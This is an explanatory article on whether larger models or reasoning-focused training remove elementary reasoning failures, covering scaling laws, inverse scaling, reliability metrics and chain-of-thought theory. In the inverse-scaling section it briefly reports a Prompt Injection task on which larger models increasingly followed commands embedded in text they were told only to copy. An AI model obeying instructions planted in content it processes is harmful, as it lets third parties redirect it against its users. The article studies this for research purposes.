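# Do larger models or reasoning-focused training remove elementary reasoning failures in language models?

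## What elementary reasoning failures are, and the two proposed remedies

An elementary reasoning failure occurs when a language model wrongly answers a question that needs no specialist knowledge and only a few steps that most people find easy. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their failures on easy questions attract attention because the same systems do well on very hard problems. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, The Indian Express reports, leading chatbots advised a software engineer to walk to the repair shop where he needed to take his car.

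Developers can try to fix elementary reasoning failures by making models larger and training them on more data, or by training models to reason at length before answering. Researchers disagree about whether either remedy removes the failures or only makes them less frequent.

This unevenness is commonly called "jagged intelligence". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the term in a social media post of 25 July 2024, using the example of a chatbot that wrongly answered which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick pointed out within minutes that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across that phrase. Karpathy contrasted language models with people, whose abilities tend to improve together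 from birth to adulthood. Someone who can solve an olympiad problem can almost certainly compare two decimals, but the same can't safely be assumed of a language model.

### What counts as elementary

The definition concerns answers, not the process that produces them. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers stood at different points in a room to show how far they agreed with provocative claims about AI. Their positions showed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for such systems, or whether the systems reason at all. Without resolving this dispute, one can still establish that an answer is wrong and that most people would answer correctly.

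An elementary reasoning failure differs from a missing fact because the model can usually produce the relevant fact when asked directly. A model that gives the wrong year for a minor treaty lacks information that more data may supply. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave twelve models requests that hide a practical impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. For some of the failures, they then asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task, and the models often stated it correctly. They did this only for failures in which the model had mentioned the obstacle and complied anyway, so the result is weaker evidence about failures in which the model never mentioned it.

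Hard problems also fall outside the definition, but the boundary is not always sharp because a task can be long without being hard. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated tasks that they could lengthen while keeping each step the same, which made the work more tedious but no more difficult. Misreading images is a separate problem. A model may miscount overlapping shapes because it extracted the wrong information from the picture, before any reasoning began. Questions in plain text avoid that complication.

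The failures that recur most often in the literature are these:

- Letter counting: a model gives the wrong number of r's in "strawberry".
- Decimal comparison: a model states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.
- Family relations: a girl has three brothers and two sisters, and a model answers that each brother has two sisters, when he has three.
- A missed everyday precondition: a model recommends walking to a nearby car wash, although the car has to be there.
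- An altered famous puzzle: a small edit makes a well-known puzzle trivial, and a model still gives the answer to the original.
- Losing track in a long easy task: a model counts words correctly in a short paragraph and miscounts them in a long one.

Long, easy tasks are a borderline case under the definition. Each step is elementary, but there are many steps, and people make mistakes on these tasks too.

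### Fundamental failures, domain limitations and lack of robustness

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) surveyed several hundred studies in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and proposed a classification of failures. Their definition of failure is broader than the one used here and includes failures in moral judgement, teamwork between models and robotics. They separate outright poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. A model that lacks robustness in this way answers a problem correctly, then fails when someone reorders the options or changes the names. They divide outright failures by scope. Fundamental failures stem from how developers build and train models, and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in particular areas, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs.

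The survey's clearest example of a fundamental failure is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot supply the equivalent "B is A". The survey attributes this to training models to predict each word only from the words before it, and notes that BERT, an older model with a different design, does not show the problem. It also cites an argument that scale alone cannot fix the curse because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items make up most of a text and most items are rare. In arithmetic, models have failed to give the last digit of a product while getting the first digit right, although the last digit is much easier for a person.

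The classification matters for the choice of remedy, because more of the same training should not fix a failure that the training method itself causes, whereas a domain limitation may improve with training in that domain. But calling a failure "fundamental" is an inference from past behaviour and can be wrong. Song and colleagues list counting as a fundamental failure even for models trained to reason, citing Malek and colleagues, whose results vary more between models than that suggests. Malek and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on counting a single letter in short paragraphs, with five attempts at each of twenty items. OpenAI's o1 succeeded at least once on every item, GPT-4o on 15% of them, and DeepSeek R1, which like o1 was trained in long reasoning, on 5%. If one reasoning model passes and another fails almost completely, the design they presumably share is unlikely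 to be the whole explanation. The categories also overlap, because the survey treats sensitivity to the order of information as a fundamental failure that also shows up as a lack of robustness.

### From predicting tokens to reasoning models

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which often span several letters or a whole word. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A letter-counting error is therefore somewhat like a misread image, because the spelling is not directly present in the input. Song and colleagues list tokenisation among the proposed causes.

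In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. Qwen3's pretraining covered about 36 trillion tokens. The training objective is to minimise the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). This does not directly reward correctness, so a correct answer becomes likely to the extent that the training text makes it a likely continuation.

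Plain scaling increases the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation, while keeping the training objective the same. Qwen3 models, for example, range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. A larger model is expected to fit the patterns of text more closely, including rare ones that a small model fails to distinguish.

*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the training stages that follow pretraining. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to train the model. In 2025, developers added a third major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

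That stage builds on the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Writing these steps helps because each token the model produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can still use a subtotal it wrote ten lines earlier. Users could already get ordinary models to write such steps by asking. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write them by default and, more importantly, favors the ones that lead to correct results.

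A verifiable reward is a training signal from a program that checks the model's answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its working and ends with a number, and a program extracts that number and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs tests instead. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the parameters to make correct answers more likely, and repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. In this basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer. Karpathy reports that habits such as splitting a problem into parts and rechecking a step emerge without anyone having demonstrated them.

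This is reasoning-focused training, and it produces a reasoning model, which usually writes out its "thinking" before it replies. The computation the model uses while answering is called test-time compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that these systems have made particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. Programs can check answers most easily in those areas. Lambert notes that the gains carry over to some domains outside the training questions, and Karpathy maintains that abilities rise sharply near the checkable domains and remain uneven elsewhere. A question about whether to walk or drive tests how far the gains carry over.

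### Why the two remedies are hard to tell apart

When a new flagship model answers a question that its predecessor missed, its developer has usually changed the size, data, reasoning training and thinking time all at once, often without publishing the details. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short commonsense questions. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and GPT-5.4, with extended thinking off, scored 70.7%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed to that 31-point gain. Much of the industry's recent progress may have come from something other than size, since, according to Karpathy, models in 2025 stayed about as large as before while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer.

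The cleanest available comparisons are between model sizes within one open-weight family and between thinking on and thinking off in a single model, but both need careful interpretation. The smaller Qwen3 models learned their final behaviour partly from the outputs of the largest ones, so their results already reflect some of the larger models' reasoning training. Comparing the family's base models, before any fine-tuning, is closer to a test of scale alone, though even their pretraining included a stage of about 5 trillion tokens with extra reasoning material.

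Switching thinking off has a different limitation because it does not show what reasoning-focused training did to the parameters beforehand. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in Qwen3, the software inserts an empty thinking section before the reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. The parameters are identical in both modes, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing out reasoning when answering. Tang found that extended thinking added 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but these gains should not be read as the whole contribution of reasoning-focused training.

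The amount of thinking matters too. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a team game rather than an elementary task, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap, all else unchanged. Under a tight cap, a model can even score worse with thinking on than off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, on grade-school maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens, scored 98.3% with thinking off and 60.0% with it on. At 2,048 tokens the two modes tied, though on only 40 problems. Scores for thinking on or off are therefore hard to interpret without the output limit.

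### Rarer is not the same as removed

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. In ten independent runs, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being right every time and an almost 100% chance of being right at least once. To have a 95% chance of getting all ten right, it would need to answer correctly about 99.5% of the time.

Reliability means how often a model gets the same question right when asked repeatedly. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) defines an upper and a lower bound on it. The upper bound, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right, and the lower bound, pass^k, is the share for which all k are right. Neither measure shows whether the remaining errors repeat or vary from run to run, because that also depends on how often the runs agree on the same wrong answer.

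Tang's results show this difference. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking averaged 80.3% accuracy and answered 74.0% of the questions correctly in every run. If every question had the same 80.3% chance of being answered correctly, the model would have gotten only about 11% of them right in all ten runs. (The paper reports ten runs but also 300 responses for 100 questions, which implies three runs and would raise the 11% to 52%.) Either way, most of the errors must come from a minority of questions that the model regularly gets wrong. Three questions got no correct answers from any model. Tang collected no human answers for comparison, so some of these errors could be due to debatable questions.

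Newer models still can't reliably repeat their successes on some kinds of task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests business workflows, which are harder than elementary tasks, and reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 58.31% on a single attempt and 46.89% when it had to succeed on all twenty. But in *CausalDS* (2026), on a small set of data-science tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the same model's success hardly varied over ten attempts, while GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 were much less consistent than their single-run scores suggested.

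A high benchmark score is not enough to show that a failure has been removed. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, point out that researchers tend to retire a test once scores reach 90 to 95% and to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. When they corrected or discarded the faulty questions in fifteen such tests, many apparent errors disappeared, but on most of the tests no model available in January 2025 scored 100%. Even a model that answers 200 out of 200 questions correctly could have a true error rate of about 1.5%, and it may fail when the same questions are worded differently. Researchers therefore use variation tests, which change the wording, names or numbers in a problem, and minimal pairs, which are two questions that differ by one small edit that reverses the correct answer.

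### Four views and four questions

Defenders of plain scaling hold that elementary failures are approximation errors, which shrink as models and data grow. Defenders of reasoning-focused training hold that models fail when they answer too directly, and that practice at working through steps corrects this. Others think neither remedy is enough because models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever put it in a remark quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Still others attribute many reported failures to problems with the test, such as an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key or a short output limit.

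They fall under four questions. Does a model still succeed when the wording changes? Does a right answer show that the model took the hidden condition into account, or could the model have reached it another way? When does longer thinking help, and when does it produce inverse scaling, meaning performance that falls as model size or thinking time grows? Does a model that is accurate on an easy step stay accurate when a task contains hundreds of such steps?

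## The case for plain scaling

The case for plain scaling starts from a regularity that has held over several generations of models. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, credit much of the field's progress to the discovery of scaling laws in 2020. These laws relate the resources that go into training to a model's loss, the average prediction error that pretraining minimises. Developers mostly plan training runs with the Chinchilla law, which Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives as:

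L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit A, B, α, β and E to the results of real training runs. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the first term. The error falls smoothly with scale, but each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters or data.

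### Why larger models should make fewer easy mistakes

Ordinary text contains a lot of evidence about easy questions. For example, a model can better predict the next word in a story about a girl with three brothers if it gets family relations right. A larger model should also fit rarer patterns, such as the effect of a "not" or an unusual condition. Scaling is a general remedy because nobody has to foresee each kind of mistake and write training questions for it.

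Defenders add that a skill can be absent from small models and present in large ones, so a failure in today's models is weak evidence that a model ten times the size will fail too. In their best-known example, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed solved examples before each question, usually eight for maths, and compared examples that spelled out the steps with examples that gave only the answer. Across five model families, from 350 million to 540 billion parameters, the written steps raised maths scores only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

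Writing out the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. (PaLM was Google's flagship family at the time.) The team also examined mistakes by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that the 540-billion-parameter version fixed a large portion of those in which the model had skipped a step or misunderstood the question. But on problems that needed only one step, writing it out helped very little or lowered the score.

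The 100-billion-parameter threshold applies to prompting the models of 2022. Developers have since trained much smaller models to write useful reasoning. The threshold still suggests that size and reasoning training partly complement each other, because written steps help only if the model can get most of them right.

The weak point in the argument is that the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so it can fall while performance on a small group of questions gets worse. Better prediction may even cause the decline, if the most likely continuation is the wrong answer.

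### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, along with the scores of GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have used to select their examples. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none won a higher prize, in part because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in practice. Crowd workers agreed with the answer keys on 98 to 100% of the examples they checked, so people could do these tasks. Because the contest rewarded failures, it shows that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is.

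McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. A model may repeat a memorised sequence instead of following the instruction in the prompt. It may imitate mistakes that people make in the training text. It may do an easier task that resembles the one it was given. Or it may pick up a misleading pattern from correct examples in the prompt.

The Memo Trap dataset shows how memorised text can override an instruction. One item asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy" and then supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The answer counts as correct if the model assigns a higher probability to "heavy" than to "fonder". A small model has memorised the proverb only weakly, so the instruction can make "heavy" more likely, but a large model has memorised it so well that "fonder" remains more likely. Accuracy fell steadily with size in most of the model families tested, and GPT-4 scored below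 chance and below every GPT-3 model. One flaw in the design is that a model could write "fonder" next and still end the sentence with "heavy", though that hardly explains why the problem grew with size.

More training data, like more parameters, can lower accuracy on some tasks. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, using copies saved throughout training. On five of twelve tasks, including Memo Trap, accuracy fell as training went on, and it fell faster in the larger models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so accuracy on these tasks could still start to rise at larger sizes.

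Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on the 11 Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As the PaLM models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four.

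| Proposed cause | Dataset | What the model has to do | Trend in PaLM, up to 540 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, including its typo | Falls, then rises |
| Memorised text | Memo Trap | End a famous quote with a different word | Falls, then rises |
| Memorised text | Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Falls |
| Memorised text | Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Falls |
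| Imitated mistakes | Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument: if p then q; not q; so not p | Falls, then rises |
| Easier look-alike task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Falls |
| Easier look-alike task | NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Falls, then rises |
| Easier look-alike task | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises |
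| Easier look-alike task | Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Falls |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls, then rises |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | Rises |

Wei and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the recovery but did not test it. One NeQA item asks what a beagle is not a type of and gives the options "dog" and "pigeon". Under their hypothesis, a small model can't handle the format and guesses. A medium-sized model associates beagles with dogs but ignores the "not", so it chooses "dog" and scores below chance. A large enough model takes the "not" into account.

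If this is right, some inverse scaling is temporary and reverses in larger models. But performance that has begun to improve with scale may still be poor. The best PaLM model was near chance on NeQA, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on NeQA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. Modus Tollens scores are hard to interpret because the right answer to every item is "yes", so a small model that habitually answers "yes" scores 100% without any logic. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, Repetitive Algebra and Hindsight Neglect, and it did well on Into the Unknown, where even the largest PaLM model had failed.

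Prompting helped too. When Wei and colleagues put a single solved example in the prompt, the four remaining downward trends became flat or U-shaped. When the example also included the reasoning, models with 8 billion parameters or more improved on almost every task. But users rarely write such examples for everyday questions, especially when they haven't noticed that the question contains a trap.

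The reversals are a reason not to extrapolate confidently in either direction. On Prompt Injection, several model families first improved with size and then got worse, as larger models became better at following instructions, including those they had been told to ignore.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

Because the prize tasks are traps, a fairer test of plain scaling might sort ordinary questions by difficulty and check whether models become reliable on the easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) applied this test to 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ending with GPT-4, ten from Meta's LLaMA 1 and 2, and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science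 questions, and transforming text, such as extracting the domain from an email address.

They measured each question's difficulty by a property that matched people's expectations: the number of carries for addition, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the place is for cities. They then used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people whom respondents expected to fail. The sum 24427 + 7120 scores about 35, and the three-letter anagram "efe" about 18. They asked each model every question in 15 different wordings.

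Larger models gave more correct answers overall, and all models did better on easier questions, but errors on easy questions remained. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level. Only GPT-4 on science questions came close to eliminating easy errors, with almost perfect results from the easiest level up to medium difficulty.

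"Less reliable" in the paper's title does not mean less accurate. Zhou and colleagues sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant covers refusals and text that fails to answer the question. As models grew and developers fine-tuned them to be helpful, correct replies and plausible wrong ones replaced avoidant replies. The team separated the effects of scale and fine-tuning by comparing matched versions of LLaMA and BLOOM with and without fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, the share of wrong answers rose with scale. Users quickly learned not to trust an early model's arithmetic, but they have good reason to trust a later model's and will sometimes be misled.

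Some of this evidence does not bear on elementary reasoning. The city questions test knowledge, and anagrams depend on spelling, which tokenisation partly obscures. The difficulty scores also reflect people's expectations, and a question that respondents thought a fifth of the population would fail is not quite elementary. Addition and simple text transformations are closer to elementary reasoning, and both GPT and LLaMA models made clear errors on easy text transformations.

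The *Nature* study left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures by four models from 2024. Two of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, had reasoning-focused training, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. o1-preview found "electroluminescence" in a scramble of 19 letters but unscrambled "myyum" as "mummy", which needs a third m, instead of "yummy". The team chose these examples by hand and did not repeat the full test, so the document shows that such errors still occurred, but not how often. It also predates every model released in 2025 and 2026.

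### Better reasoning or better guessing

A rising score on easy questions can overstate what a larger model has gained. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested DeepMind's Gopher family at six sizes, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice tests of common sense. They scored each model normally, then again with the question removed, leaving only the answer options. A model that depends on the question should then do no better than chance.

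On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short story, accuracy rose from 28.0% in the smallest model to 79.1% in the largest. Without the story, it rose from 25.8%, about chance, to 57.0%. Models that never saw the story therefore achieved about three-fifths of the apparent gain from scale. On PIQA, a test of practical know-how with two answer options, the largest model scored 80.5% with the question and 73.2% without it.

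The other two tests are more reliable because models guessing without the question stayed near chance at every size. On WinoGrande, where a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, chance is 50% and normal accuracy rose from 51.3% to 71.1%, which looks like a real gain in using the context. On Social IQa, which covers social situations and has three options per question, accuracy reached only 50.2%.

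Subtracting one score from the other somewhat understates the larger models' ability, because some wrong options describe things that would be odd in any setting, and rejecting them takes knowledge of the world. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues show that a model can raise its score on a commonsense test without getting much better at relating the answer to the question, and many elementary failures come from missing that relation.

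### Size without reasoning training

Recent evidence on size alone is scarce because most leading models now also receive reasoning-focused training. The nearest thing to a public test is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without such training. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, but *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a larger counterpart to GPT-4o and compares both with reasoning models.

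Their test consists of logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of trains heading east or west and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "an eastbound train has a long car". The simplest puzzles show one train heading each way. Later ones add more trains, more properties and longer rules. A program generates the puzzles, so a model is unlikely to have seen them before, and another program checks each proposed rule against all the trains. Each of the four tiers has 250 test puzzles, and each model gets one attempt at each puzzle.

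| Model | Reasoning training | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | 70% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | No | 90% | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 94% | 47% | 5% | 1% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 70 billion | Yes | 98% | 67% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 97% | 61% | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 99% | 82% | 41% | 20% |
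| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% |
| o3 | Yes | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that larger size brings only marginal gains. This understates the gain on the easy tier, where GPT-4.5 solved 47% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 29%. But the gain is hard to justify at the price. Running the whole test cost $576 with GPT-4.5, $20 with GPT-4o, and $207 with o3, which solved about twice as many easy puzzles as GPT-4.5.

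The Llama rows allow a closer comparison because their sizes are public. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the easy score from 7% to 22%. A 70-billion version that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model reached 67%. It also wrote about 24 times as much text as the ordinary 70-billion model, so part of its gain came from test-time compute. The two ordinary models belong to different releases, which complicates the size comparison. The test also requires answers in Prolog, a programming language, and the 8-billion model wrote valid Prolog only 80% of the time, so some of its failures on the basic puzzles may be errors in writing Prolog rather than in reasoning.

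Size seems to matter among reasoning models as well. The three GPT-5 versions, from August 2025, rank in the expected order on every tier, but OpenAI does not publish their sizes either, and the amount of reasoning differs between them. When Helff and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort to high, its score on medium puzzles rose from 41% to 63%, most of the way to the full model's 72%, while its score on easy puzzles barely changed.

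### Whether theory sets a limit

Results like these can't show what a much larger model would do. Majumdar approaches the question from information theory and asks how reliable any model could be on a given task. The answer is a "reliability ceiling":

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the correct output. H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is without the prompt, and I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. In arithmetic, the prompt fully determines the answer, so R* is 1. If half of the uncertainty depends on something the prompt leaves out, such as the reader's taste in poetry, R* is 0.5. Making a model larger cannot raise it above this ceiling, because processing a prompt cannot create information that the prompt lacks.

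Most elementary questions contain everything needed to answer them, so the ceiling is 1 and theory does not rule out a perfect model. This supports plain scaling. But the ceiling concerns how much information a model's answers carry about the right ones, which is different from how often they are right. A model that ignores the "not" in every two-option question and always picks the wrong answer has zero accuracy, yet its answers carry full information because reversing them would give the right ones. A ceiling of 1 is therefore compatible with the kind of failure that the Inverse Scaling Prize uncovered.

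Majumdar also derives a scaling law in which the scarcer resource, data or model size, determines the loss. Under that law, adding parameters without more data eventually stops helping. The derivation assumes that the statistical patterns shared across tasks follow a power law, which is plausible but not established for elementary questions.

Another result is that if every token has at least a probability ε of an unacceptable error, the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 37% for 1,000 tokens. The result requires that the error rate never drops below ε and that later text never repairs an earlier mistake. Larger models might well lower ε, and a model that rechecks its work can repair mistakes. Majumdar treats that second possibility separately by adding a perfect checker.

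### What scale has fixed and what it has left

Plain scaling has done best where small models lacked the skill. Zhou and colleagues recall that early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, and that a few generations later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI also changed its data and fine-tuning, so size alone may not explain either improvement, but extrapolating from the smaller models would have given badly wrong predictions in both cases.

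The few remaining errors are on questions well within the model's ability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add very long numbers, fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", and succeeds when the same sum appears as "3913 + 92 =". On the basic train puzzles, these errors declined slowly. GPT-4 Turbo solved 89% of the puzzles, GPT-4o 93% and GPT-4.5 94%, and 250 puzzles are too few to distinguish the last two scores. The four OpenAI reasoning models in the table failed on between 0 and 3%. On the simplest puzzles, reasoning-focused training therefore seems to have removed most of the errors that a larger model still made.

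## The case for reasoning-focused training

A language model does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token it produces, however hard the question is. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Each layer builds on the output of the layer below, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of processing before it produces a token. A longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but no extra rounds.

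Writing intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each new token joins the text that the next pass reads. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning makes 500 passes, and each can build on earlier ones. A larger model usually has more layers, but the number is still the same for every question. Defenders of reasoning-focused training therefore argue that size can't fully replace written steps, and that many mistakes on easy questions come from answering too soon.

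### What written steps make possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out which problems a transformer can solve if it can write a given number of tokens before answering. The number it needs depends on the length of the input.

| Tokens written first | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that shallow circuits can solve, which include counting |
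| About log n | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | About 1,000 | Any problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one item at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Such a machine can track five cups while someone shuffles them, since there are only 120 possible arrangements and each shuffle turns one into another. A transformer can also do this by writing down the new arrangement after each shuffle. Without written steps, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it for lists of shuffles of every length, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different are in fact the same.

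More generally, if a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about t tokens. With t tokens, a transformer can do no more than a Turing machine can in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, that a chain of thought lets a transformer with few layers solve problems for which it would otherwise need more layers as the problem grew.

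The proofs of what written steps add assume a somewhat idealised transformer, such as one whose attention ignores some tokens and weighs the rest equally. More importantly, they show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them or that a trained model would write useful steps. A model can write 1,000 tokens of irrelevant remarks without improving its answer.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start instead from a model already trained by any method and ask what it can do without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. With the chain replaced by filler or a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling, because only a fixed number of passes remain.

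They tested this on a problem much like the cups, in which the model has to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects. Sixty results are possible, so guessing succeeds about 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 items, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those written steps. Transformers trained without written steps did well only on short lists, though those with more layers handled somewhat longer ones.

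These limits concern what happens as the input grows, but most elementary questions are short. He and colleagues also point out that a model can get almost every instance of a problem right even when solving it perfectly in one pass is impossible. The theory therefore applies more to long lists of easy steps than to the car wash question, which involves only one or two inferences. For short questions, written steps help mainly because they replace a task the model has not learned well with several it has learned well.

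### How spelling out a word fixes letter counting

A tokeniser might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three ID numbers, which don't show the letters. To count the r's in a single pass, it must have learned during training that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. It then has to retrieve these facts, add the counts and produce "3" without writing out any intermediate steps.

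The model may have learned letter counts poorly or not at all, because ordinary text hardly ever mentions how many r's there are in "berry", let alone in a fragment like "str". This is a likelier problem than the model's depth, which is probably sufficient because a shallow circuit can count.

A model that writes out its reasoning can proceed differently:

1. It spells the word: s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y. Each letter is now a separate item in the text that the model reads.
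2. It goes through the letters with a running tally: s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3. To write each number, it needs only the current letter and the previous number.
3. It copies the last number as its answer, 3.

The model still has to know how the word is spelled, but text contains far more examples of spelling than of letter counts. If the model leaves out one of the two adjacent r's when it spells the word, it will get 2 even if it counts correctly.

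Reasoning-focused training makes a model more likely to follow this procedure unprompted. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning also adds abilities that the model lacked. The training does not guarantee that a model will use the procedure whenever it is needed, or carry it out correctly. DeepSeek R1 had this training and still failed almost completely when Malek and colleagues asked it to count a letter in a short paragraph. A correct answer for "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters, because public reports of the failure on that word also contain the right answer.

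### Checking and backtracking

Because the basic reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to specify which habits are useful. If solutions that include a check tend to be right more often, the model will gradually check more.

Several studies have described the resulting habits. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) identifies six patterns and finds that o1 mainly divides problems into parts and refines its own drafts. Another pattern, restating the constraints in the question, could help with a hidden condition. DeepSeek R1 shows its full reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides into phases. R1 restates the problem, works through to an initial answer, goes back over that work one or more times, and then replies.

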